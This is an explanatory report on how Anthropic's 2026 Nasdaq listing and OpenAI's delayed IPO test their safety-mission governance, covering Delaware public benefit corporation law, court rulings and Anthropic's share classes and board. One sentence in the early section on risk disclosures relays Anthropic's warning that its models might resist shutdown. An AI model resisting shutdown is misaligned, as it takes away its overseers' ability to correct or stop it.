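# Public listing and investor pressure as a test of mission governance at Anthropic and OpenAI

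## What a stock market listing tests

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that develop the large artificial intelligence (AI) models behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 after a disagreement about safety, according to the Greek business site Sofokleous10's *Anthropic* (2026). Both companies acknowledge serious dangers in the technology they sell and have adopted unusual corporate structures, which they present as a way to let a safety mission prevail over profit. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI filed the first papers for a listing in June 2026 but has since postponed it to 2027. It is not yet known whether either structure would withstand financial pressure, and a stock market listing is one of the few events that might give outsiders some evidence.

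### Why a mission, and why investors

Anthropic put its bluntest warnings in the document it wrote for investors. The 93-page risk section includes the statement that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Long risk sections are routine, but the content of this one is unusual. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that its models might resist shutdown and that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

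The case for letting a mission override profit starts from the fact that shareholders would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. They can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the loss would fall on people who own no shares and have no contract with the company. A company that considered only shareholders' returns would therefore spend less on precaution than the full harm would justify. Lawsuits normally close part of that gap, but a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe. Competition widens the gap, because a company that holds a model back for six months loses customers to a rival that does not, while everyone shares the benefit of the delay.

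Anthropic says it builds the systems it fears because it is the company best placed to deal with the risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That reasoning commits Anthropic to staying near the front of the field, which is expensive because training and running these models takes data centers full of specialized chips. The Tech Portal reports that at the end of September 2026 Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had commitments of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion of that due within twelve months. *OpenAI* (2026), from the German investor portal onvista, puts OpenAI's payment commitments at about $750 billion up to 2030.

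These bills are due in the future, and Anthropic still has most of the money it raised. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion on hand. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came mostly from an accounting revaluation of notes that convert into shares. But cash of $132 billion does not cover commitments of $895 billion. Anthropic will have to cover the difference with future revenue or more outside capital.

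### The market terms

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Before an IPO in the United States, the company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This statement, called an S-1, contains the prospectus for investors. The company may submit drafts confidentially, but it cannot sell shares until the statement takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains.

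Share classes are types of share in the same company that carry different votes or claims on its profits. Anthropic sells Class A shares with one vote each to the public, while a trust and the seven co-founders hold two special shares that outweigh them. A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group holds most of the voting power to elect directors, which exempts it from some exchange rules on board independence. Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An activist shareholder is an investor who buys shares to change a company's strategy, board or policy.

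Both companies are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the operating company.

### What happened in 2026

- 1 June: Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which gave it the option to go public after the SEC's review.
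- 8 June: OpenAI confirmed a confidential filing of its own. The journalist Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, described a possible listing in the autumn, though OpenAI said that it had not decided on timing.
- 26 October: Anthropic made its S-1 public, with the price and the number of shares still blank.
- 10 November: Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share.
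- 18 November: Anthropic priced the shares at $83 and sold about 980 million of them, up from a planned 825 million, for about $81.3 billion.
- 19 November: Trading began under the symbol ANT. The shares opened at $111.50 and, by Sofokleous10's figures, closed at $97.17, some 17 percent above the offer price.
- 1 December: Several outlets relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI now planned its IPO for the first half of 2027.

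Anthropic's base offering was the largest on record, exceeding the $75 billion that SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's total reached $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to buy additional shares. Anthropic gave its banks a similar option on 147 million shares, which could lift its total to $93.5 billion, according to the reporter Andrew Moran. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to technology companies.

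Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about 956 million of the 980 million shares were new, so roughly $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest of the proceeds went to existing holders who sold. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion counting employees' options and restricted shares. The public therefore bought only about 7 percent of the outstanding shares. Little of any pressure the listing puts on Anthropic in its first months will come from the size of that stake.

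OpenAI's postponement is well documented, but the reasons for it are less clear. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed reports that chief executive Sam Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview with Fortune on 11 September, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI felt no pressure on the matter. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety worries seriously but wondered whether fears about the future were easier to discuss than present concerns.

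Later news gives that doubt some weight. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by 1 December OpenAI had cut the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, extended the deadline and still not closed the round. Safety may well have been part of Altman's reasoning, but the valuation report came more than two months before his statement, and a company hoping for a better price also has reason to wait. An observer who knows only that OpenAI waited cannot tell whether safety or price decided the matter.

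### Listing, squeeze, campaign

"Investor pressure" can mean at least three different things, each affecting a company through different people.

A listing puts pressure on a company gradually, even if no investor wants to undermine its mission. Once the shares trade, investors price in the company's decisions within minutes, and employees, lenders and reporters can all see the result. The company must publish its results every quarter, and investors who think it misled them can sue. Investors may also pay less for the shares if they expect the mission to cost money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. A falling share price can put pressure on Anthropic to release a model early even if no shareholder demands it.

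In a funding squeeze, a company lacks the cash for things it has promised to buy or needs to build. This can happen to a private company as easily as to a listed one. Lenders and investors can put pressure on the company without holding votes, by attaching conditions to a loan or declining to invest. A board can ignore a low share price for years, but in a squeeze it has to act before payments such as bills for computing power fall due.

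An activist campaign has a sponsor and a demand, for instance that the company sell a model it has held back or replace a director. The activist uses votes, public letters and sometimes lawsuits. At Anthropic, an activist cannot win by votes, because public shareholders cannot outvote either the co-founders or the trust. They can still vote, write letters, go to court and sell their shares, so the Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) overstates their weakness when it says they will have "zero voice".

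One of the three pressures can rise while another falls. Anthropic's listing exposed it to a daily share price but also made a financial squeeze less likely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point on the day of the listing, saying that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". OpenAI is in roughly the opposite position at the end of 2026. It has no public shareholders and is having trouble closing a funding round. It reported an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for its latest quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. The two companies are therefore facing different tests, and a company that passes one may still fail the other.

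### A binding mission and voluntary restraint

Here, a mission is binding if a rule or body that management cannot override changes a decision that would otherwise have followed financial interest. Voluntary restraint is a costly safety decision that management chooses to make and could choose to reverse.

Suppose a company has finished a model that would earn $10 billion in its first year, and the chief executive and the largest investors want to release it. The company's charter requires the consent of a safety committee whose members the chief executive can neither appoint nor remove. If the committee refuses, and the model stays unreleased even after a competitor takes the customers, then the company's mission is binding.

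A second company has no such committee. Its chief executive has doubts about the tests and decides to delay an identical model by three months, at the same cost. In the second month the share price drops by a third. She decides that the tests were good enough and releases the model the next morning, and nobody has the power to stop her. Her delay may have protected people while it lasted. For the first month or so, outsiders would have found it very hard to tell the two companies apart.

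Voluntary restraint is therefore worth having, and a binding body could make bad decisions. But restraint, unlike a binding body, lasts only as long as the same people stay in charge and don't change their minds, and the pressures described above act on those people.

Statements of purpose are voluntary commitments until some mechanism backs them. The phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, by the Los Angeles Times' count, but the prospectus also tells investors that Anthropic cannot assure them it will achieve that purpose. Amodei made a similarly voluntary promise in his listing-day message. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", he wrote, for as long as safety takes, without bending to business or political pressure. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on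 its own and wanted the whole industry to slow down together. His conclusion is compatible with Amodei's promise, because a company can test its own models patiently without slowing the wider race. But management decides how much patience the promise requires, and an outsider could not easily show that management had broken it.

### Why calm years test nothing

Safety work is often profitable. Business customers do not want a model that deletes their files or leaks their data, so even a company with no mission would pay for a good deal of safety work. An observer therefore cannot tell from such work whether a company is bound by its mission.

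Probability makes the point exact. An observer who sees a company act should update as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the act if the mission binds ÷ chance of the act if it does not)

Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a company's mission binds it. The numbers in this example are invented. In a calm year, the company has a 90 percent chance of testing its model properly whether or not its mission binds. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay even after one such year or ten. In the next year, testing properly means giving up $10 billion. A company with a binding mission has an 80 percent chance of giving up the money, and a company without one has a 20 percent chance. The odds that the mission binds become four to one in favor if the company gives up the money and four to one against if it doesn't.

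A company whose mission binds nobody may still have conscientious managers, which is why binding missions must be separated from restraint. If such managers would give up the $10 billion with a probability of 70 percent, the ratio falls to 80 over 70. An observer who sees the company give up the money then learns that it is not simply pursuing profit, but almost nothing about whether anything binds it. Learning that requires a case in which management wanted the profitable option and something stopped it.

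Neither company has spent many years short of money. OpenAI's earlier funding rounds usually exceeded their targets, according to Exame, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year before. Companies growing that fast can afford to be quite cautious. A listing means more people will notice how much money caution costs, though it does not by itself create a conflict between safety and money.

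A body with a real veto may never have to use it, because managers will not bring a proposal they expect it to refuse. A long record without a veto could therefore mean that the mission constrains the company tightly or not at all. Only evidence from inside the company could show which is true, such as board minutes in which management drops a profitable plan because it expects the directors to refuse.

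## What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

A statute could in principle impose a rule that management cannot override. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware corporations governed by the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a subchapter of eight short sections. Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, and PBCs are still uncommon on the stock market. According to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are publicly traded or plan to be soon.

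### The duty to balance

Under section 362, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be a positive effect on people other than shareholders or a reduction in harm to them. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Under OpenAI Group's charter, its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

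Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the company's stated public benefit with the interests of shareholders and of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The legislature did not rank or weight the three, set a minimum for any of them, or define balancing.

The duty does differ from the one in an ordinary Delaware corporation. Directors there must seek long-term value for shareholders and may look after anyone else only as a means to that end, as Greco and Guarnera explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). If a finished model would earn $10 billion in its first year, an ordinary board could hold it back because a disaster would eventually cost shareholders more than that. It could not properly hold the model back for the public's sake if it expected shareholders never to recover the money. A PBC's board could do so for that reason,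 but it could also weigh the same risks and release the model.

### How the law protects directors

Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. The section also gives directors a safe harbor from liability to shareholders. The law treats directors as having met their duties if a balancing decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

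A careful board can easily meet these conditions. Greco and Guarnera compare the safe harbor to the business judgment rule, the presumption under which courts normally defer to directors. They cite the Delaware jurist Leo Strine, who read section 365 the same way in 2014. The safe harbor protects a board that gives up revenue for safety as well as one that studies the danger and decides that the revenue matters more.

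Section 365(c) gives directors two more protections. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. And unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the interests by a director without a conflict does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the provisions that let companies shield directors from damages and cover their legal costs.

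A charter can also depart from the balancing the statute requires in other ways. CNA reports that OpenAI Group's charter requires its board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security matters. The statute does not impose this rule on PBCs whose charters lack it.

### The benefit statement

Under section 366, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

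The board therefore sets the standards for its own performance and assesses whether it has met them. Delaware does not require an independent audit, and the company has to publish the statement only if its charter or bylaws require it. Third-party evaluation and a dedicated benefit director are also optional, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020). The same article called Delaware the friendliest jurisdiction for forming a PBC or converting to one.

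A listing somewhat strengthens this disclosure, because anyone who buys a share becomes entitled to the statement, and a company with many public shareholders could hardly keep it private. On a plain reading of the two-year rule, Anthropic's new shareholders should receive one by November 2028. OpenAI Group's PBC charter dates from 28 October 2025, so its first statement should be due by the end of October 2027, whether or not it has listed by then.

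Readers could learn quite a lot from a statement if the board picked a demanding standard, such as "We will withhold any model that fails the following tests," which outsiders could check at least in part. But the law also accepts a standard that almost any AI company could meet, such as "We will invest in safety research."

### Who may sue

Section 367 limits who can bring a suit to enforce the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is lower:

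minimum holding = the lesser of 2% of outstanding shares and shares worth $2 million

The two amounts are equal when a company is worth $100 million. Above that value, as in Anthropic's case, the $2 million figure applies. That is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, or about 20,600 at the first day's close of $97.17. The 2 percent test would have required a holding of around $22 billion at the offer price, based on the company's outstanding shares.

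The listing thus cut the stake shareholders need to sue by a factor of about 11,000. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need 2 percent of its shares, worth roughly $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in December 2026. Smaller investors can pool their shares, but they would need a very large group. If OpenAI lists, the threshold will fall to $2 million for its shareholders as well.

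Even $2 million is more than shareholders need for many other suits. Shareholders usually challenge directors through derivative suits, brought on the company's behalf, and Delaware sets no minimum holding for these in ordinary corporations, according to a casebook on the open platform H2O. A PBC shareholder who sues derivatively over the balancing duty must also meet the usual conditions, including having owned shares when the directors made the decision. A campaigner therefore could not buy shares after a reckless release and bring a derivative suit over it.

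Under section 367, only shareholders can bring this suit. If a model helped someone poison a town's water supply, the town could seek compensation under ordinary liability law, but it could not ask a court to make the board give more weight to public safety. Under section 365(b), the directors owe the town no duty on account of the mission. State attorneys general have separate powers over charities, which matter for the OpenAI Foundation, but the PBC statute gives them no role in enforcing the balance.

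Humanity, the beneficiary named in both charters, therefore depends on shareholders to enforce its interests, and they may have other aims. The same section also lets an investor claim that the board spent too much on the mission. Most people with $2 million in Anthropic stock presumably bought it to make money, although a charity or a group of employees with that much stock could also qualify to sue.

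### The first court ruling, and the sale of a company

No court appears to have enforced the balancing duty against a board. Until July 2026 there was no case law directly about PBCs, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues. On 29 July, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, ruled for the directors in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*.

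The company in the case, MPower Financing, lends money to international students. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), MPower's lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and an attempt to raise equity had failed. Two funds that already owned about 25 percent of its stock offered a rescue loan, on the condition that they could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in the last funding round, in 2021. Full conversion would give the funds nearly 85 percent of the company, and a related agreement let them choose a majority of the board. A committee of three independent directors looked for alternatives and then approved the deal. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal.

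Their argument relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision that requires directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because aiming only at price would contradict the requirement to balance three interests. He left open whether courts should still examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its everyday decisions, perhaps by asking whether the board's balancing was within a range of reasonableness.

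He did not need to settle that question, because the safe harbor decided the case. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were disinterested. To show that the members were uninformed, the plaintiffs had to allege a failure to learn about all three interests, but their complaint covered only price. They later argued that no balancing had taken place, but the court found this conclusory, as Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) recounts. The plaintiffs could then win only by showing waste, meaning that the company got essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received the cash it needed.

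The ruling offers little guidance on whether a mission can bind a board. Cooley observes that MPower's side prevailed because the plaintiffs never properly alleged a failure to balance, not because the record showed that the directors had balanced anything. The shareholders wanted a better price, and nobody in the case asked for more help for students. The case does show how a funding squeeze can shift control of a PBC. Lenders gained the right to choose most of MPower's board, and the PBC statute protected the directors who agreed to it.

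In a takeover, the ruling gives a PBC's board more choice. Suppose a board has decided to sell. One bidder offers $120 a share and plans to close the safety team, while another offers $100 and would keep it. Under *Revlon*, an ordinary board would be under pressure to take the $120 bid. A PBC's board can accept $100 if its decision is informed and disinterested, but it can also take the $120. Anthropic and OpenAI are both hard to buy against the wishes of those who hold their special shares, so this freedom would matter mostly if a board wanted to sell or if the company needed a rescue like MPower's.

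Commenting on the case, Wachtell Lipton (2026) warned that choosing the PBC form "is not a free pass" and that boards should keep a clear record of having considered each interest. Sidley noted that the safe harbor can also defeat claims against the other side of a deal, since nobody can aid a breach of duty that did not legally occur. This benefits investors who negotiate hard terms with a struggling PBC.

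### How a company leaves the form

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by changing its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), converting an ordinary company into a PBC required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock. A PBC needed the same vote to become an ordinary corporation. In July 2020 Delaware lowered the requirement to a majority for both conversions, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020).

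The same law ended the special appraisal rights that came with a conversion (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). Appraisal lets shareholders who object to a change demand cash for their shares at a court-set value. Without it, a company that drops its mission no longer risks large payouts to investors who bought shares because of that mission.

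The statute still gives the mission some protection. A charter amendment to remove it needs a majority of all outstanding voting stock, so shares that nobody votes count against the change. The board must also propose the amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so investors cannot remove the mission on their own. But if the directors and the holders of most votes agree, the statute does not stop them. Any stronger protection has to come from the company's own charter and its special share classes.

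The 2020 change probably helped the form spread, because a company that can easily leave it risks less by adopting it. According to CNA, the online marketplace Etsy said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one reason it had not become a PBC. The easier exit also makes PBC status weaker evidence of a company's commitment than it was under the old voting requirement.

### Controlling shareholders since 2025

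In March 2025, Delaware changed another part of its corporation law, the rules for deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, through a bill known as SB 21. Courts had long treated these deals with suspicion because a controller can use its power to favor itself at everyone else's expense. The Delaware Supreme Court summarized the earlier law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). A controller that received a special benefit normally had to prove that the deal was entirely fair in both price and process. To get the more lenient business judgment review, it needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders.

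Under SB 21, either approval is enough, except when the controller is taking the company private, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains. The plaintiff in *Rutledge* claimed that Clearway, an energy company, had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset linked to a wind project in Idaho. He argued that the legislature could not take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant a remedy and could not apply the new rules to past deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026.

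SB 21 also defines a controlling stockholder to include anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board, even if that holder owns little of the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation probably both qualify. The definition also covers a holder of at least a third of the votes who has managerial authority, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Amends DGCL Section 144 to Add Safe Harbors*, and this could include the entity through which Anthropic's founders vote.

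A decision to delay a model would not normally fall under these rules, because the controller gains no private benefit from it, but a transfer of money or shares between OpenAI Group and the Foundation might. A single well-run independent committee could then protect the deal from challenges by investors who thought it too generous to the Foundation or by people who thought it cheated the Foundation.

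Another part of SB 21 may matter more for the missions because it makes board minutes harder for shareholders to get. The act limits their demands to inspect company records, which Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes as a limit on "vexatious" requests. Plaintiffs need the minutes more since *Drakes Landing*, because a shareholder now has to allege that directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit, and most of the evidence for that would be in the minutes. According to Cooley, the court twice pointed out that MPower's shareholders had not asked for records before suing.

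### Permission without compulsion

The statute permits a public benefit corporation to spend on safety but does not require it to. Directors set their own standards, the public cannot sue, and a majority vote can end the company's public benefit status. By the definitions used in this report, the law allows voluntary restraint but does not by itself make a mission binding.

Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, takes a more favorable view. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025), he called the form "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with goals beyond shareholder gains, and he welcomed its use at OpenAI. "Durable" is hard to reconcile with the 2020 amendments, but he has a point about clarity, because directors who want to spend money on safety no longer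 have to pretend that the company will recover all of it.

Even without that permission, directors of any company can defend a great deal of safety work as good for business in the long run, and courts will rarely second-guess them. The PBC form helps in the rarer cases where directors admit that a precaution will permanently cost shareholders money, or where they turn down the highest bid for the company. These are also the cases where a mission would have to override profit. Anthropic has warned investors in its filing that its board may not resolve conflicts in their favor, so a shareholder who bought at $83 would have little basis for claiming surprise.

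Disclosure may have a slower effect. If a board adopts a testing standard in one benefit statement and drops it in the next, anyone who compares the two can see the change. Lawyers are also advising PBC boards to record in their minutes how they weighed each interest. Those minutes would be useful evidence, although a board can write them to justify a decision it has already made.

Anthropic treats the statute as a backstop for the rest of its structure. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share that elects most of the board, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* They would have to inform themselves about the interests of humanity before making a decision, but the statute would still let them decide in favor of profit.

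## Who elects Anthropic's directors and who can overrule the Trust

Delaware law leaves directors to balance shareholders' interests against the public's, so much depends on who elects them. At most companies shareholders do, so a director who gives up revenue for the public's sake needs the votes of the people who lost that money to stay on the board. Anthropic saw this as the gap in the public benefit corporation (PBC) form, arguing in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the form makes directors accountable to no one for weighing the public interest. It therefore gave trustees who own no part of the company the power to elect most of its directors.

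Shortly before the listing, Anthropic gave special voting rights to a second holder, its seven co-founders, who now control just over half of the vote on general shareholder matters. Two of them run the company, so how far the trustees can restrain management depends on whether the founders can bypass the Trust.

### The Trust's first three years

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. It amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. The Trust is a purpose trust, which has a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it.

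The Trust received its power in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described shares that let the trustees elect "a gradually increasing number" of directors. All three are lawyers who advised Anthropic, so their article is the designers' account. A company spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust elected one of five directors in late 2023 and was due to elect three. The board later grew to seven seats, with four allotted to the Trust.

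The founders' special share is much newer. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve it in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. That report compared the plan to the control held by the founders of Palantir, a data analysis company. Anthropic's founders already had great influence as managers and large shareholders. The new share also gives them a voting majority, which they keep however much stock the company sells.

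### Five classes of share

Anthropic calls its structure "novel" on the cover of the S-1, where it sets out five classes of common stock. The conditions that end the founders' share come from the final prospectus, as the Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026) summarizes it in *Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?*

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
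| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share | Yes | No end date; does not convert |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale or transfer to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the authorized seats | None | No fixed end; has its own conditions for amendment |
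| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general shareholder matters, including the election of all other directors | None | 450 days after a 90-day spell with fewer than three eligible founders, or on other events such as the dissolution of Founder LLC |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None | When Class F ends |

The founders hold 50.1 percent of the voting power, so they win any general shareholder vote on which they agree. The trustees have no say in those votes, but they choose most of the board, which makes most of a company's important decisions without asking shareholders. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly warns against adding the founders' share of votes to the Trust's share of board seats.

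Class N stock keeps some very large investors from voting. Mowshowitz names Google and Amazon among the holders, and both also supply Anthropic with computing power. If Google sold its stock to an unrelated fund, the shares would generally convert to Class A and the fund could vote them. The founders would lose no voting power, because the weight of their share would increase to match.

By Mowshowitz's reading, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so a well-paid engineer who has pledged nothing may have hardly any votes.

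### Seven seats

The most detailed public account of the board just before the listing comes from loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the discussion site LessWrong. On 7 October 2026 the seats stood as follows:

- Holders of common stock elected two directors, the siblings Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president).
- Investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi.
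- The Trust elected four. It had filled three of its seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth was empty.

Under the S-1, directors can be elected only by the Trust or in the general vote. On a seven-seat board, the Trust elects four and the general vote fills the other three. The S-1 does not include the preferred investors' separate right to a director, so the founders gain the deciding vote over one more seat than common stockholders used to fill. Popular AI notes that the Trust and Founder LLC can together elect every director. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers of Class A shares that they cannot swing a director election "regardless of how they vote".

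Press accounts usually say that the Trust picks four of the seven directors. Four seats are allotted to it, but one of them comes with a complication. Anthropic writes on the cover of the S-1 that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, writes that one of these seats "is trickier" than the rest.

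One possible exception would be a rule requiring the board's nominating committee to approve the candidate for that seat. The cover neither mentions nor excludes such a rule. According to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. If the founders also controlled the committee, the rule would let management block the director who gives the Trust its majority. The Trust would then have chosen three directors, the founders would have chosen three, and the seventh would be someone both sides could accept. That board might work well, but the Trust would not control it on its own, because it would need management's agreement to reach a majority.

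The empty seat had much the same effect. Although the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, the directors it had elected held only three of the six filled seats in early October. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei's side would have won a three-to-three vote.

Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust may elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to select or recommend board candidates, but it exempts controlled companies. Without the exemption, Anthropic's president probably could not serve on its nominating committee. Anthropic created the Trust as a check on management, but the Trust's power to elect most of the board also exempts the company from this Nasdaq requirement.

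### How four founders carry a vote

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1 percent of the total:

Class F votes = Class A votes × (50.1 ÷ 49.9)

If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sells another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 12.05 billion. At companies where founders hold shares with, say, ten votes each, the founders' control shrinks as they sell shares and as the company issues new stock. At Anthropic, neither changes the Class F share's 50.1 percent of the vote.

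The members of Founder LLC decide by majority how to vote the share, with one vote each. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise points out that Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

Four founders can fill any of the three seats outside the Trust's control, even if the other three founders and every outside investor oppose their candidate. The four outvote the three inside Founder LLC, which then casts its entire 50.1 percent of the vote for that candidate. Each founder had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September, counting certain options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four together own only about 7 percent of the company.

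The founders may vote their own Class A shares independently of Founder LLC. The seven of them hold about 1.7 billion of these shares, roughly an eighth of the outstanding stock, so when they agree, their combined voting power in a general vote is well above 50.1 percent.

Libnanews adds that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided there is a quorum. For example, if the founders deadlock and Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes by the same margin as it would have without them.

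If all seven people vote yes or no, one side will have at least four votes, but if one abstains and the others split three to three, neither side will, and the decision passes to the Class A holders. Public investors cannot cause such a split themselves, but a founder who disliked both options could give them the decision by abstaining.

The majority needed to direct the share also shrinks as founders leave, because the rule counts only those who remain. It takes four founders today, but would take three if five remained and two if three remained. Control could therefore pass to two people without any change to the charter.

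### After the founders

If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, and when it ends Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The founders' majority therefore lasts about a year and a half after the fifth founder leaves. Business Standard reported in September that three founders would also have to keep a minimum number of shares.

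Once Class F is gone, the Class A holders decide general matters and elect the directors the Trust doesn't choose. The Class T share remains, so the Trust still chooses most of the board. Class E ends, so employees lose their special votes.

As a further defense, Anthropic's board will become staggered once Class F ends, KSL.com reports. Directors on a staggered board serve overlapping terms, usually of three years, so shareholders vote on only about a third of the seats each year. Delaware law also generally prevents shareholders from removing these directors early unless there is cause, such as serious misconduct.

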